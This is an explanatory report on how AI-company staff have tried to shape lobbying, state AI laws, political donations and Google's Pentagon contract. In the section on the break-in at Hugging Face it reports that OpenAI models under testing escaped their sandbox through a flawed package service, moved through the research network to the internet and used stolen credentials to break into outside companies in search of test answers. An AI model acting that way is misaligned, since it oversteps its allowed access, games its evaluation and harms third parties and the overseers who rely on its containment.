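These explanations overlap, since bad publicity about LTF upset staff and their complaints generated more bad publicity. On this evidence, staff pressure was probably one cause of Brockman's decision, but "forced" in the headline of Lovely's article is too strong. The thread more clearly explains why Brockman told staff when he did, since without it he could have let the pledge lapse without telling anyone.

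### What the missing $25 million changed

LTF could easily afford to lose the donation in 2026. Matt Sledge of The Intercept analysed federal filings a week before the election in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) gives the main figures, which the table lists with the others.

| Item | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Brockmans' pledge | $50 million | Stan |
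| Paid by the Brockmans | $25 million | Stan |
| Withheld | $25 million | Stan |
| Given by Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | $50 million | Reuters |
| Received by the main LTF super PAC up to June 30, 2026 | $75.8 million | Fearn |
| LTF spending against Bores | about $8.2 million | Fearn |
| LTF network's cash in late October | $34 million | Bot Mutiny |

About a week before the election, LTF still had $34 million, which was $9 million more than Brockman withheld. It had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by October 26, and Sledge found that AI super PACs had put 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. LTF had concentrated on primaries, where it thought money did more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. Brockman's $25 million would probably have gone unspent.

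The decision also did not help Bores. LTF had been running advertisements against him for at least four months when Brockman wrote to staff, and the primary was less than two weeks away. Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher. LTF's contribution to his defeat is unclear, because groups that favour AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him, over twice what LTF spent against him. Brockman had helped pay for LTF's campaign even if he disliked it, because LTF was free to spend the Brockmans' first $25 million on races they would not have chosen.

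Staff would have struggled to find out what the money bought. Sledge reported that LTF had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group alleges breaks federal disclosure rules.

LTF did well in November by its own measure. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many of these candidates held safe seats, so the success rate is weak evidence of LTF's influence. Its network also spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in strongly Republican South Carolina. Two of the three candidates OpenAI staff had supported directly, Wiener and Rutinel, won seats in the House.

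The withheld money may matter more in the next election. LTF intends to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and another $25 million would have increased its October cash by about three-quarters. But Andreessen Horowitz could make up the difference. Brockman could also still change his mind, since he told staff only that he had no plans to give more "at this time".

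## Have staff changed which AI laws their companies support?

Staff should find it easier to change their company's position on a bill than an executive's private donation. OpenAI has changed several of its positions since 2024. It opposed one California safety bill in 2024 and resisted a softer one in 2025, but by August 2026 it was asking California for stricter rules. Some of its researchers had wanted the company to back such laws from the start, but it was also under other pressure to change. States kept passing safety laws, and in July 2026 OpenAI's own models broke into another company's systems.

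### The SB 1047 letter of 2024

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety and security protocols, which California's attorney general and a new state board would have enforced. OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation. In its letter opposing the bill, it also argued that the federal government should regulate chemical, biological and nuclear risks because they are national security matters.

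On September 9, 2024, while California's AI bill awaited Governor Newsom's decision, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement supporting it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had left Google, and Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team on controlling highly capable AI.

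Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatories, 37 of whom worked at companies that opposed the bill. The others had presumably left those companies or worked for employers that had not publicly opposed it. The 37 were still dissenting, since they publicly asked the governor to reject their employers' lobbying.

Newsom vetoed the bill. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes part of his veto message, in which he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". This objection was to the bill's design, so he may have accepted the signers' warning about dangerous models and still rejected their advice. OpenAI had no need to answer the signers, because they were trying to persuade the governor, who had sided with the company.

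OpenAI did not change its position in the following year either. Newsom asked for a bill he could sign, and Wiener followed SB 1047 with SB 53, which legislators softened to overcome industry resistance. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) urged Newsom to avoid state requirements that duplicated or conflicted with those of the federal government and the European Union. Its announcement of the letter compared differing state rules to making California's transistor makers follow different rules in each state during the Space Race. When Newsom signed SB 53 that September, Anthropic was the only major AI company that had publicly supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025).

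Public opinion does not explain much about companies' positions on AI laws in this period either. SB 1047's sponsors claimed the support of 77 percent of California voters, but OpenAI still opposed the bill.

### Illinois in the spring of 2026

OpenAI changed course much faster in Illinois. Munis (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing bills there in April 2026. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would shield AI developers from liability if they met some basic transparency requirements. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies AI law, called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". The quote comes from Transformer's account of the reaction, which Miller (2026) reposted on an Illinois politics site in *It's just a bill*.

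Transformer reported that OpenAI employees had also expressed disappointment at the company's support for the bill, in the same spring that they confronted Lehane about Leading the Future.

In mid-May OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She explained that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help bring state rules into line with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the liability clause for approval. By this account, OpenAI had not changed its mind. But for a legislator's purposes it had, because it backed a bill best known for its liability shield and objected to the shield only a month later.

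OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill that Anthropic supported. It requires the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that outside auditors must check every year whether each company is following its framework. New York's legislators had put a similar requirement in the original RAISE Act but removed it after the industry objected. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

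Endorsing SB 315 probably had some downside for OpenAI, because trade groups and the American Innovators Network, a lobby group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the bill.

Staff objected, and within weeks the company dropped its support for the bill they disliked, which fits the idea that they caused the change. But outside critics objected more loudly in the same weeks. Transformer does not report how many employees complained or whether any executive gave their complaints as a reason. OpenAI also did more than staff's complaint about SB 3444 required. It could have disowned the liability shield and stayed neutral on SB 315.

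OpenAI itself explains its support for such laws as a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", which Lehane (2026) set out on July 15 in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He wrote that one national law would be ideal, but that until Congress passes one, states can pass laws that mirror one another and "create a de facto national standard". He said these laws should share three elements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He also argued on principle that critical decisions about frontier AI ought "to be made by democratic governments, not solely by frontier labs".

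This plausibly explains why OpenAI liked SB 315, which closely follows the California and New York laws. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, similarly concludes that the three states had in effect created a national framework. But the strategy does not explain the timing. Legislators had introduced an earlier version of SB 315 in February, and a company that wanted matching state laws could have supported it then. Instead, OpenAI was backing SB 3444 in April. Possible reasons for its change of position between April and May are the bad publicity, the staff's complaints and a growing chance that the stronger bill would pass.

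Transformer leaned towards the last of these at the time, suggesting in *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* that the company "may have seen which way the wind is blowing". Two weeks later, its article *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* described how the industry's allies had spent a year blocking federal rules, only for states to go ahead with their own. A company that expects a law to pass either way has good reason to support it early, while it can still influence the details and claim some credit.

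The OpenAI employees who think they helped shift the company's stance may well be right about SB 3444. Staff had a specific complaint, they were already arguing with the team responsible, and that team could withdraw its support without losing much. OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 looks more like a strategic decision, though staff who favoured the bill would have made it easier.

OpenAI's public explanations can't show whether staff changed which laws it supports, because the company tends to present a new position as an old one and so has no reason to say who caused the change. For example, when OpenAI (2026) urged Newsom to sign SB 1119, it wrote that the bill built on youth safety measures it "has long supported", although its lobbyists had fought the previous year's bill on children and chatbots.

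### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI also said it shifted in response to its own technology, an explanation that fits the summer of 2026 far better than the spring. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools.

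KQED reports that OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking real systems. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to move between machines in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to the testing.

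SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause its model training.

A month later, on August 21, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to strengthen the law. Politico reported the request, and *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) gives the details. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information, which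 is close to what OpenAI's models had just done. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. No other major AI company had called for changes to the law.

In his July 15 essay, Lehane warned states against "policy creep" and said that federal experts should handle highly technical reviews. Five weeks later, his team asked one state to add a technical requirement that no other state had. The two positions are compatible, since developers would do the monitoring themselves, but the emphasis had clearly shifted. Press accounts trace the request to the break-in, not to any staff campaign, so the shift is a rough measure of the break-in's effect. The engineers who investigated the escape probably helped work out what monitoring would have caught it, but that would be expert advice, which companies ask for, and not dissent.

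Commercial interest is another possible motive. By August OpenAI was already paying for the kind of safeguards it wanted the law to require, which it said had taken "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, saying that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies by imposing the same costs on smaller rivals. Kimura thought the rules might also be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument against regulation a year earlier, telling Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young ones often could not. However, SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, so the smallest rivals would not face the new costs unless California widened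 the law.

OpenAI's next endorsements tell us little about who had persuaded the company, because they came so late. In September, shortly after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Newsom signed two more AI bills. Anthropic had endorsed both the month before, and OpenAI announced its support in the hours before the signing, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. The legislature had already passed the bills, so OpenAI's support could at most have reassured the governor. One of them, SB 813, sets up a system for approving independent organisations that assess AI models. A California State Senate press release calls the framework voluntary, and no developer has to use the assessors, so supporting the bill committed OpenAI to nothing.

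OpenAI still won't back some safety bills. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. These evaluators would assess the models' catastrophic risks, whereas Illinois's auditors check once a year whether a company has followed its own framework. If OpenAI staff pressed for the Massachusetts bill and the company then supported it without a new accident to prompt the change, that would be much stronger evidence of staff influence than anything in California so far.

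### The "pacing the frontier" letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers wrote that AI systems may soon do much of the work of AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

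The letter's signers were not yet asking anyone to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought this restraint made the letter work, because people who disagreed about whether a slowdown was already necessary could all sign. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total was 1,224 a day later and, according to Willison, 1,324 by early August.

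Many of the signers were senior, including Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Thezvi's list of prominent signers does not include Altman or Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its own research, published in June, pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

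The letter had many signers and was, as Fortune (2026) said, a striking statement for an industry under such commercial pressure, but it doesn't show that staff influenced their companies' policies. Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause dangerous AI work, so its employees could have published the same letter, and its chief executive could have signed it, without anyone changing their mind. A letter that the company opposes would be better evidence because it rules out simple agreement. If the company then moved towards the signers' position, staff would be one possible cause.

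Endorsement by company leaders also makes the number of signatures harder to interpret. An engineer who signs a letter next to the chief executive's name takes little risk and might even benefit. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, divided each company's signatures by its headcount on LinkedIn and got 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Anthropic may simply employ more people who worry about rapid progress, but its leaders' approval must have made signing easier. In 2024, by contrast, the 37 employees whose companies opposed SB 1047 were contradicting their employers. Even in 2026, almost a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names, so some evidently did not feel entirely safe.

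The signers' request also required nothing of their own companies, because it asked the government for tools that would apply to every company at once. A company that fears falling behind its rivals if it slows down alone loses nothing by supporting a system that would slow them all. On September 3, sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws called on the companies themselves to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with independent parties able to verify it, arguing that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). A staff letter backing that demand would have tested the companies' sincerity much more than a request to Washington.

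The letter may still have had some effect on OpenAI. Lehane's essay of July 15 discussed audits, testing and international standards at length but never mentioned slowing development. Thirteen days later, OpenAI endorsed the idea that the world might need to slow it. Bloomberg had reported before the letter's publication that staff were circulating it, so OpenAI's leaders had time to consider their response, and rejecting a letter signed by their own chief scientist would have been awkward. But the break-in had also become public in the same fortnight, and Altman soon told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. He based his view on the models' new abilities, as one would expect if the break-in had persuaded him. The two events were only a week apart, so nobody outside the company can separate their effects with much confidence, but the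 break-in seems the likelier cause.

For Google employees, signing the letter was closer to dissent because the company did not endorse it. About 199 of them signed, and Google's public position did not change.

OpenAI's endorsement could become more useful to its staff if the company's lobbyists later oppose a law that would let governments slow AI development. Employees could then quote the endorsement to legislators, much as Jain suggested doing with the June statement on Leading the Future. They would be opposing the company on a specific bill, and OpenAI would have to choose between lobbying against the bill and keeping its earlier promise.

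## Why did Google staff fail to stop the company's Pentagon deal?

On April 27, 2026, three months before the pacing letter, more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Google signed a classified deal with the Pentagon that same afternoon. The employees were opposing a government contract rather than a bill, but they needed the same power as staff who oppose lobbying, the power to overturn a political choice that managers may lawfully make. The contract also mattered in the way a law would, because a company's terms of sale were among the few things that could restrict what the Pentagon did with its models. Congress was far from passing limits on military AI, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

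### Project Maven and the pledge

Google staff had won a similar dispute in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help with targeting. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against Google's involvement and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Google's leaders resisted at first, then chose not to renew the contract. They also published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons designed mainly to injure people or for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms".

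The Pentagon continued Maven without Google and has reportedly used it for targeting in the war with Iran, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. The principles did not last either. Google had made the promise only to itself, so its leaders could withdraw it, and they did on February 4, 2025, in a post co-written by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the company's main AI lab, Google DeepMind. The post cited global competition for leadership in AI. Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", as quoted by Turner (2026) in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

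By 2026 Google had been back in defence work for some time. It had won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, The Next Web noted, and in 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter asking it to drop its military customers, according to TIME. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a platform that offered Google's Gemini models to all its personnel. So in 2026 staff were trying to stop an established supplier from expanding its military work, whereas in 2018 they had objected to one of its first moves into that work.

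### The campaign inside DeepMind

Early in 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. The fullest account of the resistance at Google comes from Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind. Turner thought losing 100 ordinary engineers would matter little to Google, but losing a few stars would hurt it badly (Turner, 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*). He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to help stop a deal. In March Dean and other Google staff signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its own dispute with the Pentagon.

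Turner also drafted a 25-page counter-offer that Google could have put to the Pentagon. It would have created a review body, staffed by the chief scientist, to advise on military and surveillance contracts. Google's cloud business would have held two of its seven seats, and the body could have delayed a contract by at most ten days. Executives could have overruled it, but AI staff would have learned of this from a yearly report. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but expected an answer to take months, and who then stopped replying. Meanwhile, senior managers kept assuring him that Google would never accept such a deal.

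This is the account of one participant, Turner, who resigned over the outcome. He infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because the final contract contains no binding limits, but Dean could have threatened to leave in private and failed to change the terms. Neither Dean nor Hassabis had any duty to give Turner a decision, as is true of most internal channels.

In March the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the court brief had made them more afraid it might back out again. So the 2018 protest was still hurting Google's credibility as a supplier eight years later. This may have worked against the staff, since a company that wants to prove it is reliable has a reason to ignore the next petition.

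### The letter and the contract

More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed the April letter. The signers argued that Google could not see how the military used its models on classified networks, so the only way to guarantee that the models did no harm was to refuse all classified work. Otherwise, they warned, harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as quoted in News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*.

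Google signed at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), so the letter almost certainly came too late. Staff had known since February that a deal might be close, but Google did not tell them when it signed. Turner heard the news near midnight in a group chat. One DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some colleagues did not know the letter existed. The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures.

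The Information obtained details of the contract, which Reuters summarised in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post but could not verify. The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides agree that it "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Legal experts said these safeguards carry no legal weight, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google says it remains committed to the principle that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight.

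Google does turn down some military work. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Reviewers can reject a project when its purpose is obvious, but not general access to a model, whose uses emerge later on networks Google cannot see. Under the classified deal, staff therefore lacked the kind of information that had allowed the Maven protesters and the drone reviewers to object.

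### The union campaign

DeepMind's London staff had meanwhile begun to organise. In April, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at the lab voted on whether to seek recognition, and 98 percent were in favour. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that only union members voted, so the figure is weak evidence of the views of the roughly 1,000 staff the union hoped to represent. The organisers wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries using its AI and to restore the old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Some staff considered "research strikes", in which they would stop doing work likely to improve Gemini significantly.

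In Britain a union can make an unwilling employer bargain through a procedure called statutory recognition. The union writes to the employer and names the group of workers it wants to represent, and the employer has ten working days to respond. If the employer refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles such disputes. The committee checks that the proposed group is sensible and that the union has enough members in it, traditionally at least 10 percent. It can then order a ballot, which the union wins with a majority of the votes cast. Until recently at least 40 percent of the whole group also had to vote yes, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 removed that rule. A union that loses must normally wait three years before applying again for the same group.

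The CWU and another union, Unite, wrote to Google in May. Google declined to recognise them and offered talks through Acas, the state conciliation service. Staff came away feeling that managers had not taken them seriously, and on November 12 the unions applied to the committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that the ballot had not been held by December 1 and that the group would include about 1,200 staff. No ruling from the committee had become public.

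Winning the ballot would not oblige Google to discuss the Pentagon. Statutory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays, and an employer negotiates about anything else only if it agrees to. Business strategy and corporate governance are out of scope, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*, and DeepMind's managers have told the organisers the same. The demand with the best chance is a right to refuse certain projects, since Google could write it into employment contracts. An ethics body would count as governance, and ending a government contract would count as strategy. Lobbying is even further out of scope, because the London staff would be bargaining with their own employer over their own conditions, while Google runs its Washington campaigns from the United States.

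British law similarly protects strikes only over a "trade dispute", which must be mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or duties. In 1977 the Court of Appeal stopped a broadcasting union from blocking the BBC's transmission of the FA Cup final to South Africa, then under apartheid, because the quarrel was not about its members' jobs. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union might have had a valid dispute if it had demanded a contract term excusing staff from such broadcasts. The DeepMind organisers want a similar term, although a later House of Lords judgment cast doubt on whether a union could turn a political dispute into an employment one so easily.

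So the union's best hope of influencing military contracts is probably indirect. Recognition would require managers to meet the organisers' representatives, and the ballot would show how many colleagues support the organisers. A new right of access to workplaces also helps unions recruit. Under it, Google agreed in November to admit Prospect, a union that is not part of the DeepMind application, to its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

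Two DeepMind researchers left in October over Google's military work. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had said in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the deal. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had helped organise the union, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the contract (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She has since concluded that petitions were not enough, telling Democracy Now! "We should have gone on strike this year" in an interview covered by HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

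Their departures did not change the military contracts, but they did lead to a change in some UK employment contracts. Both drew attention to a clause that barred staff from criticising Google for life. Within two weeks Google had said it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and had removed the lifelong part for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

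### Anthropic, OpenAI and the joint letters

Anthropic had refused the same demand in February because it wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by cutting the company off and labelling it a "supply chain risk", a designation that discourages other contractors from using its products. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California found that one version of the designation was illegal retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld another version.

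Anthropic's staff did not need to overrule their managers, because the managers had already taken the position that Google's protesters wanted. Any influence researchers had was probably over the terms of a settlement. A chief executive who gave up both limits would have risked losing people who had joined Anthropic because of its safety promises. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much that risk weighed on the negotiators, or whether they would have held out without it.

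Employees of Google and OpenAI tried to support Anthropic's refusal by publishing a joint letter that asked both companies to put their rivalry aside and reject the Pentagon's terms together. They argued that the government was exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. Nearly 1,000 people eventually signed, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. The plan was sensible because two refusals would have been much harder to punish than one. But OpenAI signed its own deal the day the letter appeared, and after that Google's managers could say that refusing would only hand the work to a competitor.

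OpenAI's employees and customers won more from their company than Google's staff did. Employees protested, at least one senior person resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman then apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Fortune that OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee against mass domestic surveillance, which Google's lacked, although OpenAI had published only part of the text. OpenAI was more exposed to pressure because it had publicly backed Anthropic's limits just before signing and because consumers could cancel their subscriptions. Staff and customers protested at the same time, so nobody can say which group persuaded Altman to renegotiate.

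### What had changed since 2018

The main change since 2018 was that refusing the Pentagon had become riskier for Google. In 2018 Google could leave one project and keep its other government business. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted the same terms from every AI supplier, had set a deadline of July 8, and had just shown with Anthropic what might happen to a company that refused. Turner, who warned managers that Google would give in, also pointed to the company's many other government contracts and its antitrust cases, which gave officials further ways to hurt it.

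The money from the contract probably mattered less. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the leading AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, very little for a company with annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. But Google's leaders had decided they wanted a defence business, which made each further contract easier to justify. In 2018 they had published principles that staff could quote against them, but by 2026 they were telling employees that Google "proudly" works with the US military.

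Organising had also become harder. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google responded to that protest by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Turner worked around such limits by posting about the Pentagon in a DeepMind discussion channel and privately inviting people who reacted with a heart to sign his petition. He gathered about 250 names in a day or two, but private messages are a slow way to reach a whole company. The 2026 letter attracted about a quarter as many signatures as the Maven petition, even though Google's workforce had roughly doubled.

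Laura Nolan also blamed layoffs, which have made ordinary engineers easier to replace and more cautious. Leading AI researchers are in a much stronger position in the labour market. DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years, according to Steinhorn, and its managers worry about people leaving. That gave a small group bargaining power, but there is no sign that they used it together before April 27. Turner had avoided building a large coalition because he thought Google could break it up by offering retention bonuses to a few members. He left in June, and René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, also resigned over the deal. Dean left during the summer, though he has not publicly given the contract as his reason. All three left after Google had signed, so the company never had to choose between the contract and the people it most wanted to keep.

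## Why do AI companies listen to their researchers, and should they?

AI companies have more to fear from a resignation than most employers do, because leading researchers are hard to replace and can take what they know to a rival. This gives some staff an influence over lobbying that no law or company rule provides. It also lets a few highly paid, unelected people affect public policy.

### The price of a resignation

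Few people have led the training of a large model. In *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, a headhunter said about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, the first stage of building a model. Much of what they know is practical, such as how to mix the data and which approaches have already failed. One full experiment can use tens of millions of yuan of computing power, so a researcher who prevents a mistake can save far more than a salary.

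Rivals hire researchers who leave almost immediately. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, announced on July 27, 2026 that she was leaving because she was exhausted. Reports that she would run a research programme at OpenAI followed two days later, according to *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Two of her co-founders had gone back to OpenAI in January. Renbarger and Weber (2026), in *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, noted that the intellectual property is mainly in researchers' minds, which makes it hard for the old employer to keep.

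The employer then has to fill the position. A technology executive quoted in TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* said that AI jobs that once took two to three months to fill now take four to six months or more. That estimate is for ordinary businesses. A frontier lab can pay more, but it has far fewer people to choose from, and its next model may be delayed.

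Executives who face an objection can compare the cost of giving way with the cost of losing the people objecting, multiplied by how much giving way lowers the chance of losing them. If a concession would remove a one-in-twenty chance of losing a team whose departure would cost $1 billion, it is worth up to $50 million. Executives probably never do the calculation this neatly, but it helps explain which objections succeed. OpenAI lost nothing when its president kept his own $25 million, and little when it stopped supporting one Illinois bill. But Google would have risked the treatment Anthropic had just received if it had refused the Pentagon.

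AI companies can refuse even very senior researchers who ask for a lot of resources. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had spent seven years at OpenAI, repeatedly asked for more resources to work on models that keep learning without forgetting. Altman was moving computing power and staff towards ChatGPT at the time. Tworek left in January 2026 after the company kept refusing him, according to The American Bazaar, which cited the Financial Times.

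Employees who are hard to replace can also use their power on management's behalf. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees threatened to leave en masse. Microsoft made the threat credible by guaranteeing a job to anyone who left. Fortune (2023) credited the threat with reversing the firing, and Altman returned as chief executive.

### Pay and movement between labs

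Pay is the clearest evidence that researchers are scarce. Curi reports that bidding in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's 4,000 staff received stock worth an average of $1.5 million each that year, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Wilkins's *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor*. The average doesn't show how much went to a few stars, but companies do not pay this much to people they can easily replace.

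High pay does not reliably keep researchers. In 2024 Google brought back Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the transformer behind modern language models, through a $2.7 billion deal with his start-up. He left for OpenAI less than two years later, according to Outlook Business' *Alphabet Loses $270 Bn After Google AI Departures*. That same week, in June 2026, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind, said he was joining Anthropic. Alphabet lost roughly $250 billion to $270 billion in market value on June 22. Financial Express' *Why Google lost $270 bn in a day* (2026) called the departures the immediate trigger but also pointed to Alphabet's heavy spending and shrinking free cash flow, so the two researchers were worth far less than the amount Alphabet lost.

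Figures on movement between companies support this. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to data cited by 宁明亮Seerning (2026) in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. The median researcher at Anthropic had been there 0.8 years, though this probably reflects rapid hiring more than departures, since its research staff grew by about 150 percent. 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, cites an estimate by the investment firm SignalFire that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way.

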